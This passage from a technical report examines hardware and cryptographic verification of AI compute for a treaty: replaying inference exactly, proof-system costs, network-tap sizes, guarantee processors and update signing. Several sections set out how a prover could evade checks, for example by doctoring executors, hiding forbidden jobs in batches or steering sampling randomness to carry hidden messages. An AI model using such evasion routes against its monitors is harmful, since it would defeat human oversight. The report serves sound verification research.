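times as much energy as one at 7 nanometres. This overstates the gap somewhat, because the names of recent nodes exaggerate how far features have shrunk. But it shows that the fast chip can afford to do hundreds of times more work than the task itself requires.

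Zebra met or beat the slow chip on some real computations, including large number-theoretic transforms, which cryptography uses heavily. The task has to be large and consist mainly of additions and multiplications in a few wide layers, because comparisons and bit operations take a lot of work to prove. The checker also needs setup work from a trusted machine, which is practical only if many runs share it. Matrix multiplication fits these conditions well, but the other steps in a language model do not. Modern proof systems handle most of those steps with tables of permitted inputs and outputs.

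### The instructor and the executor

In Cankaya's architecture, each side re-runs sampled AI work by having a small trusted device, the instructor, direct an untrusted accelerator, the executor. Cankaya describes a check on an activation tensor, the block of numbers that a model computes at one of its layers:

1. The instructor receives the prover's record, which contains the inputs, the model and the tensor that the prover says resulted.
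2. It sends the executor the inputs and the model but withholds the tensor.
3. The executor runs the model and returns its own tensor.
4. The instructor compares the two.

Keeping the expected answer from the executor prevents it from returning that answer without doing the work. The instructor only has to compare bits, manage memory and read file headers, so a programmable chip with formally verified logic could do its job.

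But the prover writes the records and could hide the false answer in the inputs. For example, a doctored executor might use a pattern in a prompt to choose which tensor to return. Each government can reduce this risk by supplying its own executor. The instructor could also check some of the executor's multiplications directly with Freivalds' test, but only if the model used exact integer arithmetic.

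### Replaying the work exactly

The instructor's comparison is simple only if the executor rounds exactly as the original accelerator did, and the rounded result depends on the order of addition. For example, if a chip keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya ran language models repeatedly on rented Nvidia accelerators with unmodified software. The results matched to the last bit when the details that the prover would have to record stayed the same, even on separate accelerators of the same type. The exceptions came from software for some compressed models that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive.

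Of those details, only the batch size, the number of requests processed together, changes from moment to moment, so the prover would have to log one extra number per step. Cankaya's simulator, running on an ordinary processor, exactly reproduced about 71 million intermediate values from one part of a small model, Qwen3 4B. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) likewise reproduced the matrix multiplications of Nvidia accelerators exactly on an ordinary processor. A verifier could therefore replay samples without an accelerator.

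Cankaya estimates that re-running 3,200 requests a day, each about 6,000 tokens long, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take about three large server processors, or at least 30 if they also had to imitate the rounding. If 0.1% of the records were false, a day's sample would include at least one false record about 96% of the time.

The simulator handles only inference on Nvidia chips. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and are now built by most leading developers. Training software adds numbers in the order they arrive more often than inference software does, although exact alternatives exist.

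### What zero-knowledge proofs cost in 2026

A zero-knowledge proof of inference would let the verifier check a result on its own premises, without rerunning the inference or needing a trusted device in the prover's building. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a system called FlashProve and suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

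*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves the computation of whole replies from small models, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) does so for models with about 30 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues collected figures for several other systems and warn against comparing them directly, because the systems differ in hardware, security level and input length.

| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens proved per second |
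|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | 2.6 |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | Server processor | About 1.5 |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 | Server processor | 2.9 |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 GPU | 53 |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One Blackwell GPU | 44 |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (16 billion used per token) | One H100 GPU | 111, in batches |

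Proving a computation still takes far longer than running it. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. The ratio is higher for fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

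Sampling makes these overheads manageable. Sable proves a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds, so one GPU can produce about 930 proofs a day. If the verifier picks the requests at random and every proof succeeds, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the day's requests had false results. This bound depends on the number of proofs, whatever the size of the data centre. Larger models would need more GPUs for the same assurance.

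The newest systems have other limits. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but its default proof covers only the next token after a given text, and it does not check random sampling. Both systems also replace the original model with an integer version. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 has the same most likely token as the original at 86% of positions. A prover would have to serve the integer version to all customers, because its proofs would not match traffic that a network tap had recorded from the original.

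### What a correct answer leaves open

A replay or a proof shows that a declared model and input produce a recorded output, but gives no evidence about other work on the same chips. TrustGuard's Sentry would likewise not stop a computer from running a forbidden program, as long as none of the program's results left through the Sentry.

Correct answers can also carry hidden messages. TrustGuard does not cover information hidden in timing, energy use or deliberate failures. A chatbot usually picks each word partly at random, so a prover that chose the random numbers could steer the reply while keeping it valid. Sable derives the random numbers from a number that the customer supplies, but under a treaty the prover could pose as its own customer. The joint coin flip in Cankaya and colleagues' gateway would suit a treaty better.

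Exact replay can sometimes reveal hidden work. Adding a secret request to a batch usually changes the rounding of the declared requests, so the replay fails unless the prover reports the true batch size. But Cankaya found that some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, occasionally gave identical results, and a prover who declared four requests and ran five would be hiding a fifth of the batch. When the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size made no difference to the results. The contents of the other requests in a batch never affected a request's result, so a prover could also declare a harmless request and run a forbidden one in its place, unless the verifier replayed the whole batch.

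Software that gives the same answer at every batch size, such as DeepSeek's software for its V4 models, makes replay easier but removes the rounding differences that could reveal a forbidden job added to a declared batch. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose rounding does depend on batch size. Even then, the prover could run the forbidden job as a separate batch, which would leave the declared results unchanged. To find it, the verifier would have to account for the chips' time and memory.

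## Functions that make the module larger

Checking an accelerator's arithmetic, or accounting for its time and memory, gives the module more to do, and each new function brings in parts that both governments have to inspect. Cankaya sets five requirements for a network tap:

- All traffic entering or leaving the monitored machines must pass through a tap.
- The tap must hash, timestamp and sign that traffic without omitting, repeating or forging anything.
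- The signed hashes must reach the verifier even if someone tries to drop or reorder them.
- The signing key must stay secret.
- The logic must be simple enough for inspectors to examine its critical parts or prove it correct.

The last requirement gets harder to meet with every part that designers add for the other four.

### The smallest useful tap

Chip designers measure circuits in gate equivalents. One gate equivalent is the area of a simple gate with four transistors. OpenTitan's *CHIP_EARLGREY_ASIC Synthesis Results* (2024) lists the area of every block in the open-source security chip, as estimated by the program that converts its RTL into gates. The SHA-256 block takes 32,700 gate equivalents, a timer 7,600 and a basic serial port 21,800. A tap made of these three would need about

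32,700 + 7,600 + 21,800 = 62,100 gate equivalents, or 250,000 transistors

The total is about 60 times the number of transistors in the warhead detector's 6502 processor, and a sixteenth of the number in a smart card chip with four million. It excludes the optical receiver, the power supply and the logic that joins the blocks.

The basic tap could already authenticate its records, because its SHA-256 block can also compute a keyed hash, which only someone with the secret key can produce. But the verifier would need the same key to check the records, so it could forge a record and accuse the prover of cheating. A digital signature prevents this only if the private key never exists outside the tap, so the tap has to generate the key itself. OpenTitan's signature engine takes 392,000 gate equivalents, and its random-number circuits take another 283,000. Together they are 11 times the size of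 the basic tap.

The two governments could avoid most of that growth by letting the verifier load the key. The prover could still detect a forged record from its copy of the outgoing signal, but would have trouble proving the forgery to anyone else.

### Faster links

SHA-256 processes each 64-byte block in 64 rounds. A circuit that does one round per clock cycle hashes eight bits per cycle, or 0.8 gigabits a second at 100 MHz. That is just enough for the 0.77 gigabits a second that Cankaya expects at the edge of a 256-GPU pod.

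The gateway for 100,000 GPUs would need 40 of these SHA-256 circuits running at 1 GHz to hash 320 gigabits a second. If each were the size of OpenTitan's, together they would take 1.3 million gate equivalents, or about five million transistors, which is more than the whole smart card chip has. They would probably be larger in practice, because the OpenTitan program laid out its circuit for a clock of about 118 MHz. Moving the data can also take extra hardware. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (Ciani, Parisi and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that gives OpenTitan's cryptographic circuits their own memory and an engine to copy data into it. SHA-256 ran up to 2.7 times as fast in that design.

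If a tap hashes raw traffic, the data centre must also store the headers that network software adds to each message, because the hash can't be reproduced without them. Data centres rarely keep these headers, and Cankaya estimates that doing so roughly triples the storage needed. The tap could instead find the messages and hash only those, but on a 400-gigabit link that parsing would take up 5–10% of a mid-range FPGA, on top of the 13% for hashing.

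The optical receiver is harder to simplify. By Cankaya's figures, a splitter that diverts 10% of the light from a 400-gigabit link gives the tap about 0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts per channel. A laboratory receiver that corrects distortion in the signal needs about 0.11 milliwatts, while one without this correction needs about 0.25. The tap receives too little light for the simpler receiver, so it needs a signal processor from an outside supplier to correct the distortion. Diverting more light would solve that problem but weaken the data centre's own link.

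Tapping each pod separately would avoid much of this. A 10-gigabit link is fast enough for a pod's edge traffic, and such links usually switch the light between only two levels, so the receiver can be much simpler. Thirteen hashing circuits at 100 MHz would keep up even with a full link. But a data centre with 200,000 accelerators has nearly 800 pods, and inspectors would have to examine, seal and guard a tap for each.

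### Keys and clocks

A device that keeps a key through a power cut needs permanent memory or a battery. OpenTitan's one-time-programmable memory and its controller take 403,000 gate equivalents, although they hold much more than one key. The second version of the chip also has a key manager with four key slots. According to OpenTitan, the manager feeds keys directly into four cryptographic circuits, so software does not have to handle them.

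Permanent memory often comes from an outside supplier because its design depends on the manufacturing process. Ciani and colleagues could not assume that researchers would have access to embedded flash or fuses for their 22-nanometre process, so they added ways to start the chip without either. Two governments that wanted a fully published design would have the same problem.

A clock needs little logic but a lot of protection, because the prover controls the building's power and temperature and could use either to stop it or change its speed. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* therefore places the clock behind the tamper sensors and gives the device its own power source. A tap that sends its fingerprints immediately doesn't need a clock, because each side can record when they arrive. A tap that sends them in batches needs a trusted clock and trusted storage.

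### Sizes of published designs

The sizes below are approximate and vary even for a single design. The SHA-3 block was 188,800 gate equivalents in one OpenTitan run and 472,500 in another. The whole chip was 4.34 million in a March 2024 run, but 4.06 million in a run that OpenTitan published five days earlier. Every figure in the last column is an estimate. Most are the gate equivalents multiplied by four, which is a crude method for blocks that contain memory.

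| Function | Design | Size | Transistors (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking signatures | Compact circuit from Petrie's off-switch | 9,000 gates | 36,000 |
| Hashing, SHA-256 | OpenTitan block | 32,700 gate equivalents | 130,000 |
| Hashing, SHA-3 | OpenTitan block | 189,000–473,000 gate equivalents | 0.8–1.9 million |
| Encryption | OpenTitan AES block | 113,000 gate equivalents | 450,000 |
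| General-purpose processor | Ibex core in OpenTitan | 263,000 gate equivalents | 1.1 million |
| Random numbers | OpenTitan source, generator and distribution | 283,000 gate equivalents | 1.1 million |
| Making signatures | OpenTitan big-number engine | 392,000 gate equivalents | 1.6 million |
| Permanent key storage | OpenTitan one-time-programmable memory | 403,000 gate equivalents | 1.6 million |
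| Hashing 320 gigabits a second | 40 SHA-256 blocks | 1.3 million gate equivalents (estimate) | 5 million |
| Complete security chip | OpenTitan, logic only | 2.2–2.5 million gate equivalents | 9–10 million |
| Parsing network traffic at 400 gigabits a second | FPGA logic | 26,000–52,000 lookup tables (estimate) | – |
| Mid-range FPGA | Kintex KU15P | 523,000 lookup tables | Over 200 million |
| Redoing samples of an accelerator's work | 1/192 of a Blackwell | – | 1.1 billion |

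An FPGA replaces gates with lookup tables that each store 64 bits. At six transistors per bit, the KU15P's lookup tables alone contain about 200 million transistors, most of which a tap would never use. These extra transistors matter little if each government trusts only its own tap, but they are a strong reason to choose a custom chip for a shared module.

OpenTitan's SHA-3 block is large partly because it protects secret keys from power measurements. A tap's hashing circuits can omit that protection because they process traffic the prover already has.

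### What the guarantee processor adds

Petrie and Aarne want much more from FlexHEG's guarantee processor. They ask for a general-purpose processor or FPGA, start-up code that rejects old firmware, quantum-resistant signatures, and duplicate cores that run in step to reveal interference. They also want the processor to be able to store months of logs, read the accelerator's memory and recompute samples of the accelerator's work.

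They describe several places to put it, and the better it can see the computation, the harder it is to install:

- **In a spare expansion slot.** This suits existing servers, and Nvidia lets such devices read the accelerator's memory. But the readings pass through other components, which an attacker could use to falsify them, and confidential computing blocks this access.
- **In the server's management module.** Operators can swap this part easily, and it already receives power readings. It is not on the main data path, so its other readings are also easier to fake.
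- **In the network card.** All traffic between servers passes through it, and a third party could supply it. The operators of large data centres would have to replace their own network protocols.
- **In the memory package or on the accelerator chip.** These positions give the best view of the work but depend on the manufacturer, and they are the hardest to audit.

The choice of position also sets the amount of traffic. AES-256 encrypts 16 bytes in 14 rounds. A pipeline with one circuit per round can finish 16 bytes every cycle, or 16 gigabytes a second at 1 GHz. Full encryption would therefore need roughly:

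| Connection | Traffic (gigabytes a second) | Pipelines | Round circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network card | 100 | 7 | 98 |
| PCIe expansion bus | 128 | 8 | 112 |
| NVLink, to neighbouring accelerators | 900 | 57 | 798 |
| Accelerator's own memory | 3,000 | 188 | 2,632 |

Encryption also makes the random-number generator necessary again, because each guarantee processor creates a random session key and sends it, encrypted, to the devices that may read its traffic. The processor must never use the same combination of key and starting value twice, because that could let an attacker work out the key. It also needs a list of the other devices' public keys, which today would usually come from the accelerator's manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party watching production publish its own list, so that outsiders can compare the lists. If the processor is too slow to authenticate all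 the traffic, it could check a pseudo-random sample.

### Counting operations and interpreting workloads

To limit the size of training runs, the guarantee processor would count the operations behind each result. A single running total would count some operations twice. If accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of 3,000. Each processor would therefore keep a separate count for every accelerator that could have influenced its data, and attach the full list to what it sends.

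For a million sources, the list takes about 30 megabytes. At six transistors per bit, storing it on the chip would take 1.4 billion transistors, so designers would probably add a separate memory chip and circuits to detect changes to its contents. The counts may come from the accelerator's own performance counters, which would bring the accelerator back into the TCB. Estimating them from the accelerator's power use would avoid that but would be less accurate.

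Interpreting the work takes even more data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator runs about ten kernels, or small programs, a second, and that describing each one takes about a kilobyte. Three months of these records come to

10 × 1,000 bytes × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 78 gigabytes

for one accelerator. A cluster of 100,000 would produce a gigabyte every second, so the processors would have to split the analysis among themselves. Petrie and Aarne also suggest having a language model review the logs on site, which would put a neural network in the TCB if the verifier relied on its verdict. Neither government could prove such a network correct in the way it could prove a hashing circuit correct.

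Designing the processor would take an estimated 10 to 40 person-years. The software to record workloads, translate them into a common format and check them would take at least another 38. Both governments would have to understand all of this code, and much of it would change as training methods changed.

### The power to block or destroy

A module that can stop a job needs to sit on the path of the accelerator's data or instructions, so the prover's work depends on the module functioning, as with the warden in the gateway. Cankaya estimates that a 256-GPU pod could earn about $100,000 a day. If each of 800 such pods lost one day of work every three years because its module blocked work by mistake, the owner would lose about $27 million a year. A hostile state could cause the same loss deliberately.

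Tamper response also makes the module larger. OpenTitan's alert handler, which reacts when another part of the chip reports a problem, takes only 78,000 gate equivalents. Most of the added hardware is the sensors, wire mesh and battery around the chip. Enclosures that derive their key from their own physical properties need no battery, but deriving the key can take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds.

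The FlexHEG memo includes the option of a fail-safe that destroys the accelerator when its power runs out, so a flat battery could cause the destruction an attacker wants. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper circuits entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely. If the agreement only requires verification, the states can leave out destruction and blocking.

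### Why security chips keep growing

Security chips tend to gain functions after their first release. The TPM standard did so between versions 1.2 and 2.0, and so has the open-source root of trust Caliptra. According to CHIPS Alliance's *hardware spec*, Caliptra 2.0 added quantum-resistant signatures, another method of key exchange, an engine that copies data to and from the host chip, and ways to unlock the device for debugging. Caliptra 2.1 added SHA-3, quantum-resistant key exchange and support for managing the keys of encrypted drives.

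These functions all have a sensible purpose, but they give inspectors more to check. *Mjolnir* counts 12,500 lines in Caliptra's main runtime firmware, which accepts over 100 commands. The code that derives identities for other components adds 14,300 lines. The start-up code and communication protocols of a second controller, which handles firmware updates, add another 12,800. OpenTitan's first updatable boot stage has only 1,300 lines.

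*Mjolnir*'s AI agents searched these programs, OpenTitan's top-level hardware code and a third project. Maintainers confirmed 64 of the agents' findings as previously unknown security bugs, 37 of them in Caliptra's runtime firmware. Some of the 37 may be duplicates, since they come from several scans of the same code. Even so, the result suggests that careful open development left many flaws in moderately sized firmware.

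A treaty module would face similar pressure to grow. Negotiators who could not agree on what to monitor might postpone the decision by asking for a device that could monitor everything.

### Ways to keep it small

Removing the firmware saves the most area. OpenTitan would be about 1.2 million gate equivalents, or 28%, smaller without its Ibex core, working memory, start-up memory and flash controller. A fixed-function device also has no software for an attacker to exploit. However, its designers have to settle every format in advance, and fixing an error means making new chips.

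An FPGA is a compromise, since its owner can correct the circuit after manufacture. The German company Infodas uses one in a network card approved for NATO secret data, and configures the FPGA in a secure facility after manufacture. However, a prover who could replace the configuration would control the tap, so the configuration needs the same protection as firmware.

Leaving the evaluation to larger computers, as in Cankaya's architecture, keeps most of the complexity out of the tap. It also lets the verifier re-examine old records with better software. But the prover has to store the data until it is evaluated, and nothing can stop a forbidden job while it is running.

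Hashing all 205 terabits per second on a pod's links to other pods would take about 25,600 circuits at 1 GHz, while hashing a 0.01% sample would take three. The prover can also label each block of data with its job and position, so the tap does not need logic to find where each block begins and ends. If the prover can neither store all this traffic nor reproduce it exactly, the tap would have to keep the sampled data itself, and a trojan in the tap could try to steal secrets from it.

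Finally, designers could divide the functions among several single-purpose chips. One chip would hash the traffic, and another would hold the key and sign the hashes without receiving any traffic. A fault in the hashing chip could not expose the key, and anyone with the traffic could recompute its hashes. But if tamper detection had its own chip, inspectors would have three designs to examine, and destroying 300 samples of each would take 900 chips. The wires between the chips would also need protection, because someone who could alter them could feed false hashes to the signing chip.

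### Updating the rules

A module that interprets workloads has to accept updates, because AI methods and the rules about them change. It therefore needs a way to check signatures, a list of who may approve an update, and a counter that prevents a return to older, flawed firmware. These parts are small, but anyone who controls them can change everything else the module does.

Petrie and Aarne propose that the module accept an update only when *k* out of *n* parties have signed it. If two rivals are the only signatories and both must approve, neither can install a backdoor alone, but either could veto the repair of a flaw that it was secretly exploiting. Adding a third party and requiring two signatures removes that veto, but lets any two parties change the device against the third's wishes. Since an update can change the list of signatories, those two could permanently remove the third party.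 States could require more signatures for a new system than for a small change within agreed limits.

If the module only reports, owners can install updates when they choose, because each report can include the version of the rules that the module applied. Enforcing new rules is harder. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor block the accelerator if the processor has not received an update for, say, three months. The signatories could then shut down a country's accelerators by withholding an update. A permanent fallback mode would protect the owner by letting the accelerator run at reduced speed whatever the signatories did. But nobody could repair a flaw in that mode without the owner's cooperation.

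A tap that only records traffic mostly avoids this dilemma. If the states change what AI systems may do, they update only the software that evaluates the records. They would need new taps only if links became faster, data formats changed, or someone found a flaw in the tap or its hash function. To prepare for a flaw in the hash function, they could inspect a second set of taps that use a different hash function and store them under joint seal.
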